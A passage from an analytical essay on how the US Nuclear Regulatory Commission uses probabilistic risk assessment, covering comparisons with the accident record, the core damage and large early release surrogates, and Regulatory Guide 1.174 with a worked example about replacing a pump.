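In 1998 the NRC acknowledged that it had neither written a formal standard for PRAs nor endorsed an industry one. It has since endorsed one through Regulatory Guide 1.200, which sets out when a PRA is "acceptable", meaning good enough for its intended use in a regulatory decision. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* says that an acceptable PRA must satisfy the staff's positions in the guide, follow a consensus standard that the NRC has endorsed, and undergo an independent peer review against that standard.

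The staff's positions cover the scope of the PRA, its technical elements, its level of detail and how well it represents the plant as built and operated. The base PRA should include all hazards and cover full-power, low-power and shutdown conditions. A particular application may need only part of it. For example, an owner who wants to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer needs less of the model than one who wants to reclassify equipment throughout the plant.

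A major aim of peer review is to spare NRC staff an in-depth review of every PRA, so they can concentrate on key assumptions and on the problems peer reviewers found. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, writes the guidance for these reviews, and the NRC decides whether to endorse it. The agency's confidence in a PRA therefore depends partly on how willing the reviewers are to criticize others in their industry.

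Peer reviewers can find a missing dependency or an unsupported failure rate, but they have no independent measurement of the core damage frequency to compare with the result. As of March 2025, the American engineering societies had a full risk assessment standard for light-water reactors at power, covering core damage and large early releases, but only trial drafts for shutdown conditions and for full Level 2 and Level 3 analyses.

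### Estimates and the accident record

Raju compared PRA estimates with the world's accident record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counted core damage at eight reactors: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. The observed frequency depends on whether Fukushima counts as three accidents or one:

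| Type of accident | Fukushima counted as three | Fukushima counted as one |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 8, or 1 in 1,906 reactor-years | 6, or 1 in 2,541 |
| Large release | 5, or 1 in 3,049 | 3, or 1 in 5,082 |

Counting three is right for the average frequency per reactor-year, because all three reactors also contribute to the total operating time. But the reactors did not fail independently, so their failures provide less evidence about the underlying rate than three separate accidents would.

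The count also depends on how core damage is defined. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), defines it as involving enough of the core to affect public health if the material escaped. The first Saint-Laurent accident melted 50 kilograms of fuel. If the accidents at Saint-Laurent and Greifswald do not qualify, five damaged reactors remain, or 1 in 3,049 reactor-years. Raju's count of large releases is open to a similar challenge, because it includes Three Mile Island, where the containment held back most of the radioactive material.

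By any of these counts, core damage has been more frequent than PRAs suggested. WASH-1400 estimated a frequency between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 reactor-years, about 5 to 50 times lower than Raju's main figure. The gap is much larger for new designs. Westinghouse estimated 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ a year for its AP1000, or about once in 2 million years. If every reactor in the record had been that safe, the expected number of core damage accidents by 2012 would have been 0.008.

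From this Raju calculated that the chance of the true frequency being as low as Westinghouse's estimate was about 3 in 10²⁵. Raju assumed at the outset that all accident frequencies were equally plausible and that every reactor had the same one. The result refutes the idea that past reactors were as safe as the AP1000 is supposed to be, but Westinghouse did not claim that they were. Raju also tried a model in which safety improved with experience, and the probability was still only about 1 in 10¹⁷. But that model limited the total improvement to a factor of 50, which ruled out Westinghouse's estimate from the start, because the estimate implies that the AP1000 is about 1,000 times safer than the historical average. Raju has a good case against trusting the estimate without further evidence, but the accident record alone cannot show that it is wrong.

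The American record is a closer match for American PRAs, but it provides little information about how often core damage occurs. Suppose 100 reactors run for 40 years, roughly the scale of American experience. If core damage occurs on average once in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of exactly one accident is 16%. If it occurs once in 2,000, the chance is 27%. A single accident like Three Mile Island is therefore only weak evidence for one frequency over the other, even though they differ by a factor of 10.

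After Fukushima, critics complained that PRA estimates were well below the worldwide statistics and that PRAs had not predicted the accident. Apostolakis, by then an NRC commissioner, began a project in 2013 to answer them. According to Siu and colleagues, he was concerned that the first complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis and the second on a misunderstanding of PRA models. A PRA estimates the frequencies of many possible accident sequences and does not forecast which will happen next. However, a PRA is still flawed if it omits the sequence that happens or greatly underestimates its frequency.

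### Near misses

Because core damage is so rare, the NRC also studies less serious events. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, after a panel of outside experts reviewed WASH-1400. For an event such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. When equipment was out of order, they calculate how much the probability of core damage rose during that time, and count the case as a precursor if the increase was at least 1 in a million. In the invented plant above, a year with one pump broken would add about 94 in a million to the probability of core damage.

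*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any 10-year period since the program began. Ten of them occurred in 2024. In July of that year, Unit 1 at the South Texas Project lost outside power, an event with a core damage probability of 4 in a million. Failures of emergency diesel generators have become more common, with 16 such precursors in three years, matching the record.

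Hunter takes the lack of a statistically significant increase as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. The evidence for this is thin, because two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk, and two cases are too few to establish a trend in serious events.

The program is only a partial check on PRA. The initiating events and equipment failures are real, but the NRC uses its own PRA models to estimate what might have followed. If those models omit a way the precursor could have gotten worse, they will underestimate how dangerous it was.

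### A PRA of a whole site

Most PRAs cover one reactor at a time. In its Level 3 PRA project, the NRC has tried to cover two reactors, their spent fuel pools and the dry storage of used fuel at a single site. It chose Units 1 and 2 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose owner had volunteered. The project could be used to better understand how plant risk compares with the safety goals.

Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project*, considered the site's sources of risk together in a draft report. Because time and money were limited, the team aimed to demonstrate a method rather than quantify the full risk. It looked for dependencies between the units, estimated how often both cores would be damaged, and worked out one scenario in which the reactors and fuel pools all release radioactive material at about the same time. One event can damage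 several reactors, as at Fukushima, where a single tsunami led to three damaged cores.

For the project, the NRC changed some of the information about Vogtle and substituted its own assumptions and methods, and it warns readers not to use the reports to assess the plant's risk. For the real plant, Southern Nuclear's *10 CFR 50.54(f) NTIF 2.1 Seismic PRA Submittal* (2017) estimates the frequency of core damage from earthquakes at 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, or about 1 in 360,000, and of large early releases at 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Those estimates do not cover other hazards.

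### The dispute over reliability

Lochbaum mainly objects that PRAs describe plants that are better than the real ones. Analysts assume, for example, that the design contains no errors, although owners reported 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's head of research, conceded in 1999 that risk assessments did not deal with design failures, which he called blunders rather than random events. Apostolakis also lists design errors among the limits of PRA, along with software failures and a plant's safety culture. But he cites an NRC finding that only 1% of the design violations reported in 1998 had any safety significance. The number of errors therefore exaggerates the problem, although one serious error in equipment needed during an accident could matter more than hundreds of trivial ones.

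Analysts can sometimes answer such a criticism by extending the model. Lochbaum objected that PRAs treated the reactor pressure vessel as unbreakable, even though the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had closed in 1992 because its vessel had become brittle. The NRC later supported PRAs of this danger. Siu and colleagues report that these PRAs indicated a much lower risk of cracking than earlier estimates, and that the agency gave owners the option of a less restrictive rule.

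Apostolakis argues that PRA finds dangers that traditional analysis misses. WASH-1400 revealed a significant path by which radioactive material could bypass the containment building. Engineers using a traditional method had put 106 failure scenarios for the space shuttle's auxiliary power units on a critical list. In a PRA, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the risk from those units, and two of the 20 were not on the list.

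These successes support some uses of PRA better than others. Finding a dangerous sequence is useful even if analysts have missed several more. But the missed sequences matter when an owner wants to drop an inspection because it does little to reduce the calculated risk, since the inspection may protect against one of them. Lochbaum's complaint was largely about this second use.

Apostolakis insists that independent experts must review a PRA before anyone uses its results in a decision. Alexander, a computer scientist at the University of York, replies that this kind of defense depends on telling good risk assessments from bad ones, which is a difficult and obscure skill. The standards behind Regulatory Guide 1.200 make the task more systematic, but reviewers still have to judge whether the assumptions are sound.

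Downer and Ramana (2020) make a more fundamental objection in *Empires built on sand*. Engineers normally learn how reliable a machine is by watching many copies of it in service. No reactor design will accumulate the millions of reactor-years needed to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 2 million, so the figure depends on the engineers understanding the reactor almost perfectly. Anything they misunderstood may also have led them to design the reactor badly.

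Downer and Ramana illustrate this with the AP1000, whose emergency cooling depends on a water tank on top of its shield building. John Ma, an NRC engineer, objected that Westinghouse had analyzed the building's strength with software meant for more regular structures. The agency replied that it had no basis for rejecting the analysis without specific information that the results were materially wrong. It certified the design without resolving the technical question.

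Such doubts matter more when the calculated frequency is very low. Suppose analysts calculate a core damage frequency of 1 in 2 million, but see a 1% chance that they have made a mistake and the true figure is 1 in 10,000. The mean is then about 1.5 in a million, three times the calculated value, and two-thirds of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Design improvements that lower only the calculated frequency could reduce the mean by at most a third. If the calculated frequency had been 1 in 20,000, the same doubt would have raised the mean by only 1%. Downer and Ramana's argument is therefore very strong against the tiny frequencies that manufacturers quote for new reactors, but much weaker against the higher estimates typical of older plants.

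## Core damage and early release frequencies as stand-ins for deaths

The health objectives limit a neighbor's risk of death, which analysts can estimate only at the end of a Level 3 PRA. The NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure for Future Plant Licensing* (2007) notes that each level of PRA takes more work and gives less certain results than the one before. It judges a full PRA impractical for every decision that needs an estimate of the change in risk. In 2000, Travers gave another reason for using stand-ins: a plant's owner controls the equipment and procedures that determine whether radioactive material escapes, but not what happens to it afterward.

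The NRC uses two surrogates for deaths because they are easier to estimate. One is a core damage frequency (CDF) below 1 in 10,000 a year. The other is a large early release frequency (LERF) below 1 in 100,000 a year. LERF covers large releases of radioactivity that happen before people nearby can evacuate.

### The hierarchy of 1987

In May 1987 the ACRS proposed that the NRC arrange its goals in a hierarchy. The top level would guide broad policy and comparisons with other industries, while the staff would use the lower levels for specific regulatory decisions. The NRC's history gives four levels:

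1. The two qualitative safety goals.
2. The two quantitative health objectives.
3. A large release of radioactivity less than once in a million reactor-years.
4. Objectives for the plant's own performance. Core melt should occur less than once in 10,000 reactor-years at all but a few existing plants, and fewer than 1 in 10 core melts should lead to a large release. A further objective would measure how well people ran the plant.

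The ACRS considered the measure of operation essential but left its development for later. In 1990 the commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but said it could not be quantified in the same way, and they told the staff to treat it as a major uncertainty. The surrogates the NRC eventually adopted include no separate measure of operation.

*Formulation of a Large Release Definition and Supporting Rationale* (Taylor, 1990) listed seven tests that the ACRS had suggested and the staff had developed for a lower-level objective. The objective should be consistent with the level above it and simpler. It should provide a basis for assuring that plants meet the safety goals, without being so conservative that it creates a new policy in practice. It should also apply broadly, make sense to the public and fit how analysts already use PRA.

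The ACRS explained its concern about hidden tightening in a letter on the NRC staff's 1991 plan for applying the goals. It read the goals as defining how safe is safe enough, with no expectation that plants should do better. If the staff used a surrogate ten times stricter than the health objectives, it could, without a Commission vote, demand ten times as much safety as the commissioners had chosen.

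Plants differ in their design and surroundings, so the same release frequency poses a greater risk to the neighbors of some plants than of others. A single frequency limit strict enough to guarantee the health objectives at the plant where that risk is greatest is therefore too strict for the rest.

### The failure to define a large release

The third level depended on the meaning of "large", which the 1986 policy statement had left undefined. In 1989 the staff suggested defining a large release as any that could cause one early death off the site. The commissioners asked for a new definition that did not depend on a plant's surroundings. The commissioners knew that the proposed frequency was stricter than the health objectives, but thought the difference was within a factor of ten.

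Taylor, then the NRC's executive director for operations, offered two alternatives in December 1990. The first counted any accident with severe core damage, a breach of the reactor's cooling system, and early failure or significant bypass of the containment. It didn't require calculating how much radioactive material escaped, but the result would depend on what "early", "failure" and "significant" meant. The Surry plant in Virginia was well within the health objectives. Its estimated frequency of core melt with containment bypass was 5 in a million a year, and its estimated frequency of core damage with early containment failure was 3 in 10 million a year. Surry would therefore miss the guideline by a factor of five if every bypass counted, but meet it easily if none did.

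Taylor preferred the second alternative, a fixed amount of radioactivity. The staff would calculate how large a release had to be to cause at least one early death at a representative site and expected to finish within six months of approval.

The calculation did not give a usable answer. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Definition of a Large Release for Use with the Safety Goal Policy* (1992), the staff found that limiting releases just large enough to kill one person would keep the risk far below the health objectives. The health effects also depended in complex ways on the plant and the accident. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant and a release kills one of them. If such releases happen once in a million years, the average resident's risk of being killed by one is 1 in a billion a year. The health objective allows 1 in 2 million,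 which is 500 times as much.

In May 1993 the NRC staff concluded that a frequency of one in a million a year would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, however a large release was defined. Counting only very large releases would have narrowed the gap without closing it. Even if every release gave the average neighbor a 3% chance of dying, the yearly risk would be 3 × 10⁻⁸, or one-seventeenth of the health objectives' limit. The mismatch came largely from the frequency, which the commissioners had proposed before anyone had decided what counted as a large release.

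The ACRS supported ending the work. It argued that a definition would either replace the safety goals or, if it matched the health objectives, be redundant. The redundancy argument is weak. A surrogate is supposed to match the objective it represents, and it is useful because it is easier to estimate. The committee's better reason was that limits on core damage and containment failure could already serve the same purpose. The commissioners stopped the work in June 1993.

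### How early releases replaced large ones

The idea returned in a narrower form in 1995, when the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organization, introduced large early release frequency (LERF) in a guide for plant owners. Under the guide, a release counted as early if the containment failed before the reactor vessel was breached or within four hours afterward, with an opening big enough for the containment's contents to escape within an hour. A release through a path that bypassed the containment during core damage also counted. In both cases the material had to escape "unscrubbed", meaning without passing through something, such as a pool of water, that would trap much of it.

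The NRC adopted large early release frequency (LERF) in 1997 but defined "early" in terms of evacuation. A release counts if it is significant and unmitigated, happens before people close to the plant have effectively evacuated, and could cause prompt health effects. The staff chose a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the old figure of 1 in a million, because existing probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs) indicated that this was enough to meet the prompt-death objective without being overly conservative. The NRC's *An Approach for Estimating the Frequencies of Various Containment Failure Modes* gives analysts a simplified way to estimate LERF from a PRA.

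The core damage figure dates back to the ACRS's trial goals of 1980. In June 1990 the commissioners called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for rules on preventing accidents, but said the staff should not impose such benchmarks as requirements. Neither surrogate is in the policy statement, because the commissioners declined to issue the revision that would have added them.

### Deriving the two surrogates

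To check a surrogate, analysts multiply its frequency by the probability that an average neighbor dies if the accident happens. They then compare the result with the health objective. The NRC's researchers took both probabilities from a Level 3 PRA of Surry:

| | Prompt death | Cancer death |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate (per year) | LERF of 10⁻⁵ | CDF of 10⁻⁴ |
| Chance of death if the accident happens | 0.03, within 1 mile | 0.004, within 10 miles |
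| Resulting risk (per year) | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Health objective (per year) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Objective divided by risk | 1.7 | 5 |
| Frequency that would just meet the objective | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. For prompt death, they assumed that all the risk came from one type of accident, in which a large hole opened in the containment before anyone had effectively evacuated. For cancer, they assumed that every core damage accident happened with the containment open, and they took the probability of death from the high end of a very uncertain range.

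White (2024) reexamined the Surry results in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* to see how much these assumptions mattered. White wrote the paper for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors. The release used to derive 0.03 accounted for only 8% of Surry's risk of prompt death, and the release used to derive 0.004 accounted for 0.2% of its risk of cancer death.

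White's tables can also be used to calculate a more typical risk by averaging across the listed releases, weighted by frequency. For prompt death, the average neighbor's chance of dying after a release is about 0.011, so a LERF of 10⁻⁵ would produce a risk 4.4 times below the objective instead of 1.7 times. For cancer, the average is about 0.00028, so a CDF of 10⁻⁴ would produce a risk about 70 times below the objective. Even this cancer estimate assumes that every core damage accident leads to a release like those in the table, but a working containment would prevent many of them.

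By this measure, the core damage benchmark seems to fail the test against hidden tightening. Travers acknowledged in 2000 that it could be more restrictive than the health objectives for most plants. The better defense of the benchmark is that it also serves the 1986 statement's separate aim of preventing severe core damage. That aim rested partly on public confidence, which an accident can erode even if it harms nobody. Three Mile Island counts fully toward CDF, although its containment largely worked. The figure of 1 in 10,000 also predates the Surry study, so the derivation shows that the benchmark is strict enough for the cancer objective but does not explain where it came from.

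The LERF benchmark has much less room for error. If the chance of death after an early release were above 0.05 at another plant, a LERF of 10⁻⁵ would no longer ensure that the plant met the objective. Both probabilities come from one plant and from accidents that begin with internal failures. An earthquake that damaged the reactor could also block the roads and delay evacuation. At Surry, a release that White does not class as early contributed 24% of the risk of prompt death, the largest share. Adding that share raises the derived risk to about 4 × 10⁻⁷, which meets the objective by a factor of only about 1.3.

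### Reactors and harms the surrogates do not fit

The derivation covers one reactor, but a neighbor faces the risk from every reactor on the site. Suppose two large reactors each have a LERF of 10⁻⁵. With the Surry figure of 0.03, each adds 3 × 10⁻⁷ to the neighbor's yearly risk of prompt death. Together they add 6 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the objective even though each reactor meets the benchmark.

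Adding the risks of two reactors can also underestimate the danger if both release material at once. Analysts usually assume that radiation causes no prompt deaths below a threshold dose, such as 150 rem to the bone marrow. Two releases that each delivered 100 rem could therefore cause prompt deaths if they happened together, but not if they happened years apart.

Adding up core damage frequencies can overstate the risk from small reactors. Twelve reactors with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ each would have a combined frequency of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, above the benchmark for one large reactor, even though each small core contains much less radioactive material. In 2007, NRC researchers proposed comparing the combined risk from all new reactors on a site with the health objectives, but excluding any reactors already there. This would have been a major change in practice, but it would still have ignored the risk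 that existing reactors pose to people living nearby.

The surrogates also depend on the type of reactor. "Core damage" describes what happens when solid fuel in a light-water reactor overheats, and it has no obvious equivalent in a reactor whose fuel is already dissolved in molten salt. A release from a gas-cooled reactor would differ greatly in size and timing from one at Surry. The researchers noted that few, if any, Level 3 results existed for such designs. Without them, analysts cannot estimate the chance of death after a release, which they need to derive a frequency from the health objectives. The NRC faced this problem again when it wrote rules for new reactor types.

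Like the health objectives, the surrogates do not measure contaminated land. If a containment fails two days after everyone has left, the release adds nothing to LERF, however much land it makes uninhabitable. CDF counts the accident, but gives it the same weight as one in which nothing escapes. Taylor cited calculations for the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania showing that a release about large enough to cause one early death would also cause about 1,000 later deaths, cost a billion dollars in off-site measures and close ten square miles of land for a long time.

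Level 3 results would not solve this problem either. Travers explained that much of the population's dose after a large release comes from contaminated ground and food, so it depends on when the authorities move people away. The studies he cited assumed that people would have to leave if staying would give them more than 2 rem in the first year or 0.5 rem in any later year. With stricter limits, analysts would calculate fewer cancer deaths and more abandoned land for the same accident, and the plant would look safer against the cancer objective.

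### Good prevention and poor containment

A plant can meet both benchmarks without a working containment. Suppose its estimated CDF is just under 10⁻⁵ and its containment always fails early. Its estimated LERF is then also just under 10⁻⁵, which meets the benchmark. But the neighbors' safety depends entirely on the CDF estimate being right. If the true CDF is ten times higher, so is the LERF, and the plant exceeds the LERF benchmark by almost a factor of ten. With a containment that worked nine times out of ten, the same error would leave the LERF just within the benchmark.

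Limiting the conditional containment failure probability, which is the probability that the containment fails if the core is damaged, addresses this weakness. The ACRS's 1987 proposal amounted to a limit of 0.1, which the commissioners accepted in June 1990 as an objective for "evolutionary" designs, which improve on existing light-water reactors. The ACRS wrote in 1993 that such an objective could help prevent a plant from having "great core protection but marginal containment performance". The limit also connects the two surrogates, since a CDF of 10⁻⁴ multiplied by 0.1 gives 10⁻⁵.

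Because the limit is a ratio, a safety improvement can make a plant fail it. Suppose a plant has 100 core damage accidents per million years, 5 of them with containment failure, for a ratio of 5%. The owner then installs a pump that prevents 60 of the accidents the containment would have withstood. Of the 40 that remain, 5 still involve containment failure, so the ratio rises to 12.5% and the plant no longer meets the objective.

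The commissioners anticipated this problem in 1990. They told the staff not to apply the limit in a way that discouraged prevention, and they were willing to accept a deterministic alternative. In 1993 they approved a deterministic goal alongside the ratio for new designs with passive safety systems, which depend less on pumps and outside power. Under this goal, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins in the more likely severe accidents. Preventing other accidents does not make the goal harder to meet.

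The large release guideline also remained in use for new designs, even though nobody had defined a large release. For its advanced boiling water reactor, General Electric chose a dose limit so low that any release the NRC might call large would exceed it. The company used that limit, rather than a definition of a large release, to show that the design met the guideline.

In 2012 the commissioners decided that new reactors should switch to LERF by the time they first load fuel, and that the NRC should then stop using both the large release frequency and the containment ratio. The ratio therefore influences how a new reactor is designed but does not limit its risk in operation. Operating plants can exceed a containment ratio of 0.1 for some hazards while meeting both surrogates. For example, the 2017 estimates for Vogtle imply that about 12% of core damage accidents caused by earthquakes would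 lead to a large early release, although both frequencies are far below the benchmarks.

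## How the NRC weighs risk numbers when a plant asks for a change

Plant owners often want to change something the NRC approved when it licensed the plant. They may want to test a valve less often or keep a backup generator out of service longer for repairs. If the owner supports the request with a PRA, the NRC must decide how much weight to give the PRA's risk estimate relative to the deterministic rules.

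The commissioners set the general policy in an August 1995 statement on PRA. They told the staff to use PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as the state of the art allowed, and in a way that complemented the deterministic approach and supported defense in depth. They also told the staff to use it to remove unnecessary conservatism from existing requirements and, where appropriate, to support new ones under the backfit rule. Owners still had to comply with a rule until the NRC changed it. The commissioners expected the policy above all to improve safety decisions, but also to reduce unnecessary burden on owners.

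The policy did not specify how large an increase in risk an owner could request. The staff addressed this in 1998 with Regulatory Guide 1.174. Its third revision, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (NRC, 2018), covers changes to a plant's "licensing basis", the rules, design descriptions and commitments under which the plant runs. It applies only to changes that need the NRC's approval, and owners may justify a change in other ways.

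### Five principles and two sets of limits

A change should satisfy five principles:

1. It meets the current regulations, unless the owner asks for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the 1986 safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects.

Only the fourth has numbers attached. The staff drew them as a chart, with the plant's existing CDF along the bottom and the proposed increase up the side. The lowest band, for very small increases, runs the full width of the chart. The middle band stops where the existing CDF reaches 10⁻⁴ a year. Everything else is a region in which the staff would not normally consider a request. A second chart does the same for LERF, with every limit ten times lower, and a change has to pass both:

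| Increase in CDF (per reactor-year) | Increase in LERF (per reactor-year) | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers it without a calculation of the plant's total CDF or LERF |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ and the total LERF below 10⁻⁵ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

Even in the first row, if there are signs that the plant's total is well above the benchmark, such as a worrying operating history, the staff would expect the owner to look for ways to reduce the risk instead of adding to it. A change that clearly lowers both frequencies automatically satisfies the fourth principle.

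The NRC explained that it could, in theory, let owners drop every measure that adequate protection did not require and that brought too little benefit for its cost. It allowed only small increases in risk because PRAs are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. Plants should therefore run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection", and the staff gave the benchmarks derived from the safety goals as an example of such a margin. This is the closest the guide comes to placing adequate protection on a numerical scale. A plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ is supposed to be safer than the legal standard requires, but the staff did not say by how much.

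### Replacing an automatic pump

Suppose a plant has a CDF of 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year. One of its defenses is an automatic backup pump that fails once in 100 demands, and accidents that only this pump can stop begin once in 10,000 years. The pump is expensive to maintain. The owner wants to retire it and have workers connect a portable pump by hand, which analysts expect to fail once in 25 attempts. The increase in CDF is

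10⁻⁴ × (0.04 − 0.01) = 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

This puts the request in the middle band, so the owner must also show that the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴. That limit applies to the risk from all hazards, including fires and earthquakes, and to shutdown as well as full power. With the change, the calculated total is 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the owner's PRA covers only equipment failures at full power, everything it omits must add less than 5.7 × 10⁻⁵. A qualitative argument may be enough when the calculated total is far below the limit. If an omitted hazard could affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a PRA standard for it, the owner has to assess that hazard with a PRA that meets the standard.

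The staff assesses the increase in LERF separately. If 1 in 10 of the additional accidents leads to a large early release, LERF rises by 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is also in the middle band. But if the old pump mainly protected against accidents that bypass the containment, almost all of the additional accidents could cause such a release. LERF would then rise by nearly 3 × 10⁻⁶, about three times the largest increase the staff would normally consider, even though the increase in CDF is the same.

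Even if the plant passes both numerical tests, the NRC can refuse the change. The owner is replacing a machine with a procedure, and the staff may find that the plant now relies too heavily on people to make up for missing equipment. The safety margin might also be small, for example if workers need 25 minutes to connect the pump and the fuel can go only 30 minutes without water. If a regulation requires an automatic system, the owner also needs an exemption. The South Texas Project sought an exemption when it used a risk estimate to address debris that could clog its emergency sumps.

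The limits are also flexible in the other direction, so an owner whose estimate is slightly too high can argue that the analysts made pessimistic assumptions or that the change has benefits the PRA does not include. The staff called the lines between the bands "intentionally blurry". The nearer a result is to a line, the more closely NRC technical staff and managers review it. The lines are firm only where the NRC has already authorized an owner to approve its own changes. That owner must go back to the agency if its estimate exceeds a limit.

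### When the estimate is uncertain

The result for the pump depends mostly on how reliably the workers connect it. If they fail once in 10 attempts instead of once in 25, the increase in CDF is 9 × 10⁻⁶, just inside the middle band. If they fail once in 5, it is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost twice the band's upper limit. A range this wide is realistic for human performance in an accident.

The first comparison with the limits uses the mean. If the analysts assign an 80% probability to a failure rate of 1 in 25 and a 20% probability to a rate of 1 in 5, the mean increase is 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the request stays in the middle band. The owner must then test whether reasonable alternative assumptions would change the conclusion. A rate of 1 in 5 would change it, so the owner would have to explain why that rate does not apply or compensate with measures such as more training or closer monitoring.

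Under the PRA standard that the NRC endorses, an alternative assumption is "reasonable" only if it is broadly accepted among experts and has a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace. This prevents an endless search for objections, but it also means that an owner need not test an assumption that is somewhat less well supported and implies a much higher risk. An assumption with a 20% chance of being right might not qualify, even though it accounts for about 60% of the mean increase in this example.

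For hazards missing from the PRA, the NRC suggests extending the analysis, applying stricter limits, or designing the change so that it does not affect those hazards. The last option is the most convincing when possible, because the missing hazards then do not affect the decision. However, it works only for hazards the analysts know they left out.

An owner can also combine changes. If improving another pump at the example plant reduced CDF by 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, the net increase would be 5 × 10⁻⁷, in the lowest band. The staff limits such combinations. The changes should be related, and an owner should not offset a greater risk from fairly likely events with a smaller risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Without this restriction, an owner could offset a well-understood increase in risk with a reduction that comes mainly from a very uncertain part of the model.

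Twenty changes like this one would together take the plant from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, even though each is small by the guide's standards. The staff therefore expects the decision to account for earlier changes and their combined effect.

### Defense in depth in the 2018 revision

The commissioners had told the staff in 2011, and again in 2016, to describe defense in depth in the guide more precisely. The 2018 revision divides it into four layers: a robust design that makes accidents less likely to start, measures to prevent core damage, containment of radioactive material, and protection of the public through siting, sheltering and evacuation. Owners then evaluate a change against seven considerations:

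1. Keep a reasonable balance among the layers.
2. Avoid relying too much on procedures and programs in place of equipment.
3. Keep redundancy, independence and diversity in proportion to how often a system is needed and what would happen if it failed.
4. Keep defenses against common-cause failures.
5. Keep multiple barriers to the release of radioactive material.
6. Keep defenses against human error.
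7. Continue to meet the intent of the plant's design criteria.

The portable pump does badly on the second and sixth because it replaces equipment with a procedure and creates a new task that workers must perform during an accident. If the workers could not show that they would do it reliably, the NRC would have grounds to refuse the change regardless of the CDF.

The first consideration partly addresses the paradox Dana Powers noticed, that an analysis is used to decide where to put the protection against its own errors. An owner may use PRA results to show that the layers remain balanced, but must also give reasons from traditional engineering. The third consideration reintroduces the paradox, because an owner who wants to give up some redundancy should show that the loss does not significantly increase risk, usually with a PRA.

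The industry thought the draft was too detailed. The NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* records the Nuclear Energy Institute's objection that calling the seven items "factors" might be overly prescriptive. The institute pointed out that the commissioners had said in 2016 that the agency should not develop a formal, agency-wide test for adequate defense in depth. The staff renamed the items "considerations". The institute also wanted to delete the seventh item, arguing that nobody had defined the "intent" of a design criterion and that owners already had to comply with the criteria under the first principle. The staff kept it, reasoning that a change could comply with the regulations and still undermine the criteria's purpose.

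The institute complained that the guide was both too prescriptive and too vague. The two complaints are compatible, because an owner who must address an item without knowing what would satisfy it has more work and no more certainty. But a precise test would have to state how much redundancy or human reliability is enough, and the industry did not want that either.

The institute also asked whether several small effects could together amount to a significant loss of defense in depth. The NRC agreed that they could and revised the sentence, but the new wording accepts a change if there is no significant effect on any single consideration "or" no significant effect on all seven together. Read literally, passing either test is enough, so an owner could ignore the combined effect that the revision was supposed to capture.

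### How far the principles constrain judgment

The staff expects a change to satisfy all five principles and says that no single analysis is sufficient. A very low CDF therefore cannot compensate for the loss of a layer of defense, whereas in a risk-based system the portable pump would pass.

The principles differ in how firmly they bind. The first is a legal requirement. The third is fairly concrete, because engineers can check a design against codes and the limits in the plant's safety analysis. An owner may propose to revise those limits, however, if enough margin remains. The fourth gives numbers, but the staff may depart from them. The second depends on words such as "significant" and "excessive", which the guide illustrates but does not define, so two competent reviewers could both read the guide correctly and still disagree about the portable pump.

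Monitoring, the fifth principle, can correct some mistakes. Workers who fail one attempt in five on average would have only about a 1% chance of completing 20 drills without a failure, so 20 successes would be good evidence that they are more reliable than that, at least in drills. Owners can also count pump and valve failures, but they cannot observe a change in core damage frequency (CDF) from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. They must keep the monitoring results at the plant for inspection but do not have to send them to the NRC.

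The five principles therefore determine which questions an owner and the staff must answer, but much less often the answers. They still improve on unstructured judgment, because the staff has to document its reasons and a critic can see which principle a decision neglected. However, they do not settle what an official should do when the risk estimate is acceptable and defense in depth is in doubt. The NRC's staff faced this problem in 2001, when the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to postpone an inspection.

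### Sorting equipment and grading inspection findings

Since 2004, the regulation 10 CFR 50.69 has let owners use risk estimates to decide which equipment needs the strictest quality controls and testing. Traditionally, these requirements applied to equipment classed as "safety-related" under the deterministic rules. Owners who adopt the regulation also sort equipment by its significance to safety. They may relax the special requirements for safety-related equipment of low significance, but must give appropriate attention to other equipment of high significance.

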